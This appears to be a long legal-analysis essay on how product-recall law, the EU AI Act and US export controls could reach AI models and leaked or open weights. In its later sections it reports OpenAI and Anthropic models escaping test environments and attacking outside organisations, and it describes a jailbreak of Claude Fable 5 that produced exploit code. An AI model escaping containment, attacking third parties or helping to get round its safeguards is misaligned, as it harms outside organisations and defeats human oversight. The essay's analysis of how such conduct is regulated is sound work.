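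If a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order its maker, importer, distributor or retailer to stop supplying it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After offering a hearing, the FDA can amend the order to require a recall. But the statute bars it from ordering a recall from individuals, who are entitled only to a warning. The FDA could therefore order a company to recall a diagnostic model from hospitals, but not from a patient who had downloaded it.

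### Suing the object itself

A recall order needs a company to carry it out. When there is no such company, American law sometimes lets the government sue the dangerous object itself, in cases such as *United States v. Ninety-Five Barrels*, a 1924 Supreme Court decision about vinegar. These suits are the closest thing to a legal power over something that nobody owns.

Under section 2061 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can sue a consumer product itself if the product presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The CPSC can sue the manufacturer, distributor or retailer at the same time and ask the court to order a recall. The suit against the product follows the procedure for claims against ships. The government files a complaint in the district where the product is, and officers seize it. Anyone with an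 interest in the product may come forward to defend it. If no one does, the court can condemn it by default, so the government does not have to find an owner.

In the 2010 edition of the U.S. Code, a separate CPSC seizure power covers products that break a safety rule or a sales ban, but only while they are in commerce or held for sale. Section 2061 has no such limit, so it might allow the government to seize a product from a consumer's home, which an ordinary recall cannot do. American chemicals law also allows suits against unlawful substances and articles containing them (*15 USC 2616*).

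A court can condemn a seized product without ordering its destruction. In 1963 federal officers seized more than a hundred E-meters, devices that the Church of Scientology used in counselling, because the FDA objected to the medical claims made for them. The church defended the devices, and in 1971 a judge condemned them but let the church have them back for religious use, with warning labels. A court could similarly return a seized model on condition that the holder restored its safeguards, though the E-meter case took more than eight years.

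In a suit against a weights file, the government would have to identify the file as a consumer product, though it is unclear whether a file counts as an "article", and then say where the file is. If a copy is on a server in Virginia, officers can seize the disk, or the court can order the data centre to disable access to the copy. If another copy is in Oregon, the government would have to sue there too, although courts can combine similar cases.

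The government might try to avoid this by describing the weights as a single intangible thing, identified by a digital fingerprint and present wherever a copy exists. American courts hear suits against intangible things such as internet domain names and bitcoin. But one registry controls each domain name, and transferring a bitcoin leaves the previous holder without it. Seizing one copy of a model gives a court no comparable control over the other copies.

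### Waymo's cars and other people's computers

Recalls of driving software can work well when the maker keeps control of every copy. Waymo owns its whole fleet of driverless taxis. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, keeping them away from faster roads where flooding was likely.

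A second recall came after Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and had finished all 3,871 vehicles by 29 June. It sent no notices because there were no owners or dealers to notify.

A software recall can come after the repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that had hit chains and gates. The recalled equipment was an old version of the software, which Waymo had replaced throughout the fleet by December 2024. Waymo declared the recall in May 2025 to meet its reporting duties.

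Updating every vehicle does not guarantee that the repair works. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 17 November 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses that were letting children on or off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, and that most of the violations it is examining happened after the update. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further school-bus incidents from January 2026.

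The construction-zone repair was also insufficient. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo announced another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, but had no permanent remedy at the end of November and kept its cars off all freeways in the meantime. A developer of downloaded weights cannot impose a temporary limit like that, so if a repair failed, users would be left with whichever faulty version they had.

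Recalls of ordinary products are much less complete. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told a workshop in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The overall figure is higher because companies can easily collect goods still in warehouses and shops. The 6% figure probably understates the effect of recalls, since some consumers may have thrown the product away without telling anyone. Car recalls are more complete than those of most consumer goods because governments keep records of who owns each car. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office put the average completion rate for vehicle recalls at about 65%.

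Downloaded weights are more like products in consumers' homes than registered cars, because a hosting site may know which accounts downloaded a file but not who copied it afterwards. People have reason to return a faulty heater, since they get a refund and avoid the risk of a fire, but someone who downloaded a model because it lacks safeguards gains nothing by installing a version that has them. The recall completion rate could therefore be lower than 6% among the users who worry a regulator most.

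### European recall law

European law deals with software more directly, through three recent measures that people easily confuse.

| | General Product Safety Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since 13 December 2024 | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
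| Software sold or supplied on its own | Not mentioned in the definition of a product | Covered if its expected use involves a connection to a device or network | Covered |
| Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| What it provides | Withdrawal and recall | Withdrawal and recall | Compensation |

The General Product Safety Regulation covers risks to consumers' health and safety that more specific EU laws do not address. It defines a product as an "item", supplied for payment or free, that consumers are likely to use. During the debate on the regulation, some legislators wanted it to cover standalone software. *No, standalone software isn't a "product"*, a post on Project DISCO, a technology industry association's blog, argued against treating software like a fountain pen. The final text requires authorities to consider a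 product's learning functions and cybersecurity, but it does not say whether software alone is an item. A regulator could argue that it is, and a developer could reply that legislators would have said so if they had meant to include it.

If weights counted as a product, the authorities could order a business to withdraw or recall them, and the business would have to contact every affected consumer it could identify. It would normally have to offer them a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. Unlike the EU AI Act, the regulation defines recall only as getting a product back from consumers, which makes little sense for a file.

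The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, is a better fit because it expressly covers software. But it defines software as computer code, and a developer might argue that a file containing only weights is data. That argument would be harder to make if the download included the program for running the model. The Act covers downloads more readily than hosted services, many of which fall under other cybersecurity rules.

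National authorities can order a business to repair, withdraw or recall a product that presents a significant cybersecurity risk. General EU rules on market surveillance also let them require a business to destroy a dangerous product or make it unusable. These orders apply to companies that make, import or distribute the product, but not to a person who downloaded it for private use. The Act is mainly concerned with weaknesses in the product itself, so it applies more naturally to a model whose files let attackers take over the user's computer than to one that helps its user attack somebody else.

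The exception for open-source software depends on commercial activity as well as price. The Act probably doesn't cover a university that publishes weights for research, but it may cover a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services. The Act's definition of open-source software also requires a licence that lets everyone freely use, change and share it, so a model with use restrictions like Llama's would not qualify. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and do not face fines.

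Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties. A company that sells a fine-tuned version of a model could therefore have to recall it, even if the original developer had no such duty. The Act also requires a manufacturer to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes and can no longer meet its obligations. It doesn't require anyone else to take over the repairs.

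Most of these requirements will not apply to models already on the market in December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The EU AI Act separately gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, including recall.

The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer when a defective product injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data, but it gives authorities no power to recall a model. Software counts as a product, and a company that builds a free open-source model into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the model. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control. Courts will have to decide whether publishing an update is enough when the weights have already been downloaded.

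## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The EU AI Act regulates some models directly, so an authority using it does not have to prove that a weights file is a product. The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks and other people can build it into many kinds of software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test, under which a model probably qualifies if training it took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computing went into it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

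Only the Commission, the EU's executive body, can enforce the duties of companies and others that provide general-purpose AI models, and it does so through its AI Office. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models and any others with a comparable impact. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models in this group must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

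### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It says it prefers technical discussions with providers and treats its formal powers as a fallback. The first formal step is normally a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it.

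Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, but does not mention weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and whatever access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators are testing. The provider must give this access whether or not it owns the weights.

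The European Commission's *Article 93*, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026, allows the Commission to request that a provider:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The power to request a recall has no condition of its own. Read literally, it lets the Commission request the recall of any general-purpose model if this is "necessary and appropriate", even if the model poses no systemic risk and the Commission has not evaluated it. A provider would object that it is inconsistent to require an evaluation before the Commission can request a better filter but not before it can request a recall. A court would probably not treat an evaluation as a fixed requirement, but EU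 law requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall would be hard to defend as proportionate without good evidence about the model.

The Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a provider that ignores a request. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It can also review the Commission's other decisions, according to the passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

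Fines are the only penalty that Article 101 clearly provides. Its rules for setting amounts mention periodic penalty payments, which grow until the offender complies, but the article never expressly authorises them. A rich provider might therefore pay and keep its model on the market, although the Commission could presumably fine it again if it still refused to comply. These articles also give the Commission no power to seize a server or erase a file itself.

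Many cases may end in a settlement. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting anything. If the provider's model has systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce that risk. For example, it might promise to offer its next model only as a hosted service until outside experts have tested it. The Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or the risk changes significantly.

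### Keeping a model off the market in an emergency

The ordinary route could take months, but a developer can publish weights in an afternoon. Regulation 2026/1755, in force from 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets the Commission act faster. It can order urgent interim measures against a provider, including a ban on making the model available, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence on its face shows a breach, though the investigation is not finished.

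For open weights, this order is most useful before the release, because even a day later it would come too late for the copies already downloaded. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, and they can usually work this out before training starts, so the Commission should know that a powerful model is coming. If the developer then announces a release without having assessed the risks, the Commission could forbid it.

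The legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the Act that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings about fines. Neither article mentions emergency bans, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted. In response, the Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission had an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases. That precedent helps the Commission, but a ban on a model's release is a severe measure to base on an implied power.

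Enforcement is also uncertain, because Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. The Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying infringement, or make a request under Article 93 alongside the order and fine the provider for ignoring the request.

### What it means to recall a model

Article 93 refers to withdrawing or recalling "the model", but the Act defines those terms only for AI systems. The simplest solution is to apply the same definitions to models, so that disabling a model would count as recalling it. Words in the same statute usually have the same meaning, and under the recitals the rules for models continue to apply when a model is part of a system.

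A provider could argue instead that the legislators deliberately left models out of the definitions, so recall has only its consumer-law meaning of getting a product back. But getting a file back makes little sense, and courts tend to avoid interpretations that make a power useless.

The European Commission's guidelines describe the power as "recalling the model from the market". That phrase might mean that the provider only has to stop supplying the model, including to existing customers. This would be enough for a hosted model, because all its customers would lose access. For downloaded weights, however, recall would then be almost the same as withdrawal, although Article 93 lists them separately.

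Carrying the definitions over to models is the best of these readings, but it may not cover hobbyists. A system recall concerns products supplied to deployers, and hobbyists are not deployers. If the same limit applies to models, a provider might not have to try to disable copies on home computers. The Commission can avoid much of the dispute by listing in each request the exact steps it wants. It would need to do this anyway, because a provider can hardly be negligent for failing to carry out an instruction that nobody can interpret.

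### Who is the provider of free weights

Only a provider can receive a request under Article 93. A developer that publishes its weights for free is still a provider if it does so in the course of a commercial activity and under its own name. The European Commission counts the first upload to a public repository as placing the model on the market, and treats the developer as the provider rather than the hosting site, such as Hugging Face. If a group of organisations develops a model together, the group's coordinator is usually the provider.

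The commercial requirement may exclude some releases. A company that gives away weights to attract customers is clearly engaged in commerce, but a student who posts a model as a hobby probably is not. University releases fall between the two.

A developer outside the EU can also avoid being the provider by clearly prohibiting anyone from distributing or using the model in the EU. If a European business then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission regards that business as the provider. The business would have to answer a recall request for a model it did not train and whose training data it may never have seen.

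### Who is the provider of leaked weights

A developer that already offers a model as a hosted service in the EU is still its provider if the weights leak, because offering access over the internet counts as placing the model on the market. The guidelines also treat the theft of weights as a serious incident, which the provider of a model with systemic risk must report to the AI Office.

On a literal reading, a model that leaks before any release has no provider, so the Commission has nobody to ask for a recall. A provider must have both developed the model and put it on the market. The developer has not put it on the market, and the thief who posts it did not develop it. None of the examples in the guidelines covers a leak.

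The Commission could still treat the developer of a stolen model as its provider in two cases. First, it regards internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, so a developer that was already relying on the stolen model to run its business might be the provider. Second, it treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model. If the thief took an unfinished version of a model that the developer already sells, or later releases, the developer would be the provider of that model throughout its life.

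The Commission might also pursue a company that builds leaked weights into a product. A business that imports a model whose developer has excluded the EU is treated as its provider, so that someone is responsible for every general-purpose model on the European market. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to the company using leaked weights. But that rule concerns models that a developer chose to supply somewhere. Extending it to stolen weights would stretch the Act's definition of a provider considerably, because the company neither developed the model nor had it developed.

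### Who is the provider of altered weights

Most people who alter a model do not become providers. The European Commission thinks they should become providers only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the alteration took more than a third as much computing as training the original. Training compute grows in proportion to both the number of weights and the amount of data, so to reach that threshold, someone fine-tuning a model would need about a third as much data as the developer used. The Commission acknowledges that few people do that.

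If the person altering the model does not know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Anyone whose changes to a model with systemic risk cross the threshold takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

This test excludes the people a regulator might most want to reach, those who remove a model's safeguards, because doing so takes very little computing. The Commission could argue that its compute threshold is only indicative and that a model without safeguards presents a significantly greater systemic risk, but its own guidelines make that harder to argue. When a developer contends that its model has no systemic risk, the Commission refuses to take safeguards into account because, in its view, a risk that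 is being managed still exists. On that reasoning, it is difficult to say that removing safeguards creates a new systemic risk.

The original developer remains responsible for considering what happens when users make small changes to a model. The Commission transfers responsibility to people who make very large changes, partly because the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting risk. However, anyone publishing weights in 2026 can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards.

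If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer modified the model. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding this and does not consider who owns them.

### Exemptions for open-source models

Open-source providers have fewer duties unless their model has systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
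|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| A public summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and protection against theft | Does not apply | Required |

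The exemption from appointing an EU representative matters most for a recall. A Chinese or American company that publishes a smaller open-source model may have nobody in the EU who can receive a request or answer for it. The request would still be valid, because the exemptions do not cover Article 93, but it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no European business.

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for access. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. It can't ban commercial use or require further permission once a product has a certain number of users. However, the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

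The open-source exemptions are also the only part of these rules where doubts about ownership could cause problems. The guidelines describe an open-source licence as something that "makes use of copyright". If copyright does not protect weights, a strict reader might conclude that no open-weight model can have such a licence, so every provider must produce the full documentation. That would be strange, because weights without copyright protection would be freer than any licence could make them. But the guidelines also describe a licence more broadly, as permission to use a model on stated terms, and a court would probably prefer that description.

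### A recall request after the copies have spread

If the Commission asks a company to recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded a million times, the company can stop offering the download and stop running the model for customers. It can also warn the public, publish a safer version and write to every business it knows to be using the old one. It could give hosting sites the files' digital fingerprints and ask them to remove exact copies. If the model's licence allows termination, the Commission might ask the company to terminate it, though the legal effect would be doubtful.

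The Commission could not reasonably fine the company for failing to delete files from other people's computers. The Act defines a system recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" a result, which suggests that a provider complies by taking the right steps even if many copies remain. A fine also requires intention or negligence. The hosting sites and the people with copies are not providers, so they can ignore a request addressed to the company without breaching Article 93.

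The Commission has a stronger case about the release itself. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, the Commission says that providers may find it harder to reduce risks after an open release, so they may need to assess and reduce systemic risks before publishing the weights. A company that skipped this step could face a fine for the release even if it later carried out the full recall. The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine, though an investigation restarts this period, up to a maximum of about ten years.

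Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties. Until then, the Commission would struggle to use a breach of those duties as grounds for recalling Llama 3.1, which was published in 2024. A recall request also covers only the European market, so a provider could block European visitors and keep offering the file elsewhere. A European who wanted the file could get around the block.

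### National authorities and the systems built on a model

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each EU country, can act against businesses that use a model after its developer has lost control. Their powers cover AI systems, such as a chatbot or recruitment tool built on the model's weights, but not a weights file alone. Under Article 79 of the Act, a national authority that finds a system breaking the rules and endangering health, safety or fundamental rights can order the responsible operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

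"Operator" is a much broader term than "provider" and includes importers, distributors and deployers. An authority can therefore act against a company that uses an abandoned or stolen model in its business, even if the company did not build the system. The authority does not have to find the model's developer or show that anyone holds rights in the weights. These authorities also enforce the Act's prohibitions, such as the new one on apps that create fake nude images. But an order about one company's system does not cover another company's system built on the same weights, and the authorities cannot act against hobbyists.

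The AI Office takes over supervising a system when one company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When a European start-up builds a product on somebody else's open weights, a national authority generally supervises the product and the Commission supervises the model's provider. A faulty hiring tool might therefore lead to two investigations, and only the national one could require the start-up to switch the tool off.

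### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers within about five weeks of getting them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It did not name the developers.

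Two incidents that summer made security urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

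The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it might do so in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It is therefore still at the first formal stage, well short of requesting a recall. It also has few staff for a technical investigation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit just before the powers took effect.

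The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts both incidents outside the Commission's powers because they happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

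The Commission's position has a firm basis in the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing, selling or using them. The Commission also points out that some duties, including the duty to notify the Commission about a powerful model, have to apply before release. Those duties would have little effect if the research exemption covered everything before release.

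The companies can reply that a developer becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, so it has no provider's duties for a model it is still testing. This argument is strongest for a model that is never placed on the market. It is weaker if the tested model was a version of one already on the market, or if the company released it afterwards, because the Commission treats all versions from the same initial training run as one model.

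The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent that broke into another company's network was being tested in those conditions, but this argument is unlikely to succeed. The Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agent to break into other organisations.

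The outcome will also affect unreleased models whose weights leak. If the Commission can enforce duties during development, it can fine a developer for poorly protecting an unreleased model's weights. If the companies' interpretation prevails, these rules may not require the developer to protect those weights or to help recover them after a leak.

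## US export controls and emergency shutdown powers

The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have so far produced only requests for information. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter, and within hours Anthropic had switched off two models for every user in the world. The letter relied on export controls, which restrict what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. They apply whether or not anyone owns the item. But they don't cover most information that is already public, so they are weakest against weights that have spread publicly.

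### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

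Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way of wording requests that got round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so it included some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did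 not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic cut off all users of both models because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Lutnick had not told it to switch anything off, and Americans could lawfully have kept using the models. The rule was about foreigners, but it had the same effect as a worldwide recall. A company that already verified its customers' nationality might have kept its American users.

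The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it, and Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It later found that every other model it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code, which, if correct, means that switching off Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers.

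Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy help review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an order of this kind did not need their formal approval.

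### How Anthropic got its models back

The Commerce Department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 was back in general use the next day.

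In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, and computing power to test them.

Export rules do not let the Commerce Department order a developer to modify a model. Lutnick still obtained a modification because he could keep the licence requirement in place until he was satisfied. That pressure worked on a company that could not use its best product while the requirement lasted, but it would work less well on a developer that had already given its weights away.

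No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, as The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a contractual right to use the model. Legion also argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind these controls. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging government agencies, so anyone who brings a similar case would first have to show that the department acted outside its powers altogether or broke the Constitution.

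The threat of another letter may now be enough to make companies comply. Kessler told the committee that companies know the Bureau has tools to limit the spread of models if companies do not cooperate. On 26 June OpenAI released its newest model to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. By early August the administration had reportedly settled a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but had not published it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

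### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send one without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but none had been nearly as broad as this one.

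Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that models this good at hacking could present such a risk, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner in every country. The government's best answer is probably that Anthropic could not tell who was behind an account, so a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as a Canadian lawyer.

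The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress questioned its use in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), and asked whether the department had followed the process for identifying such a technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review, which suggests that the department had not followed the process.

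A more basic objection is that using a hosted model may not involve an export. Under the regulations, a person exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that foreigner's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or code.

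The Bureau's past statements support that objection. When it defined "release", the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) wrote that an inspection must actually reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as falling outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend those controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks the power to control remote access today. That is a fair inference, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

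The government could reply that access transfers a model's abilities even if its weights are not shared. A rival can send a hosted model huge numbers of questions and train an imitation on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the original source code. If that laborious extraction does not turn access into a release, distillation probably doesn't either.

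Rozenshtein suggests another route. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. This is a good argument for controlling that answer, but it would justify banning the whole model only if the safeguards were so weak that such answers were likely to get out. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak.

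### Why weights fit the rules better

None of these difficulties arises when someone transfers the weights themselves. Someone who sends a weights file from California to a laboratory in Beijing has sent an item abroad. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, because weights are the technology itself and not just a product of it.

Access by foreign staff inside the United States is slightly harder to classify. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign engineer the weights is probably a release of technology. But if weights are more like object code, as developers say when they claim copyright, the deemed-export rule might not cover them. Sending them abroad would still be an export, because that part of the definition covers all software.

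How the regulations apply depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will receive or use it. Ownership hardly matters, and the definition of an export mentions a transfer of ownership only for spacecraft. The Bureau has said that when a hacker breaks into a database and transfers controlled technology, the hacker, not the victim, has caused the release and needs the authorisation. A thief who sends leaked weights to a foreign buyer can therefore break export law even if no one owns the weights.

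An "is informed" letter, however, binds only the person who receives it. A letter to Anthropic would not require a hosting site or a thief to get a licence, so the Bureau would have to notify them separately or publish a general rule. The Bureau could extend control to copies already abroad, because the regulations also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another. In practice, a holder in a country that will not help American prosecutors can ignore these controls.

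Export controls also don't oblige anyone to delete existing copies. The Bureau can forbid a holder to pass the file on, but a licence requirement doesn't stop one American from giving the file to another inside the United States.

### Weights that are already public

The export regulations mostly don't cover information that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so exempt, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website.

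| How people get the model | Do export rules cover the weights? |
|---|---|
| They use it as a hosted service | Yes |
| The developer sends the weights only to approved researchers | Yes |
| The developer posts the weights under a permissive licence | No |
| The developer posts the weights with limits on their use | Probably not |
| A thief sells the weights privately | Yes |
| A thief posts the weights publicly | Unclear, but probably not |

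Even when the rules cover a file, its holder may not need a licence to export it. Most exports need one only if the item is on a control list, the recipient is restricted or the Bureau has sent a letter requiring one.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that this exclusion might have given Anthropic a way out in June. That seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain its weights.

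The exclusion plainly applies to an open-weight model under the Apache or MIT licence. Licences that limit use, such as Meta's for Llama, raise a small doubt because they put conditions on people who share the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that copyright protection does not count as a restriction on dissemination. By the same reasoning, a licence that lets anyone pass the weights on should not prevent them from counting as published, even if it forbids certain uses.

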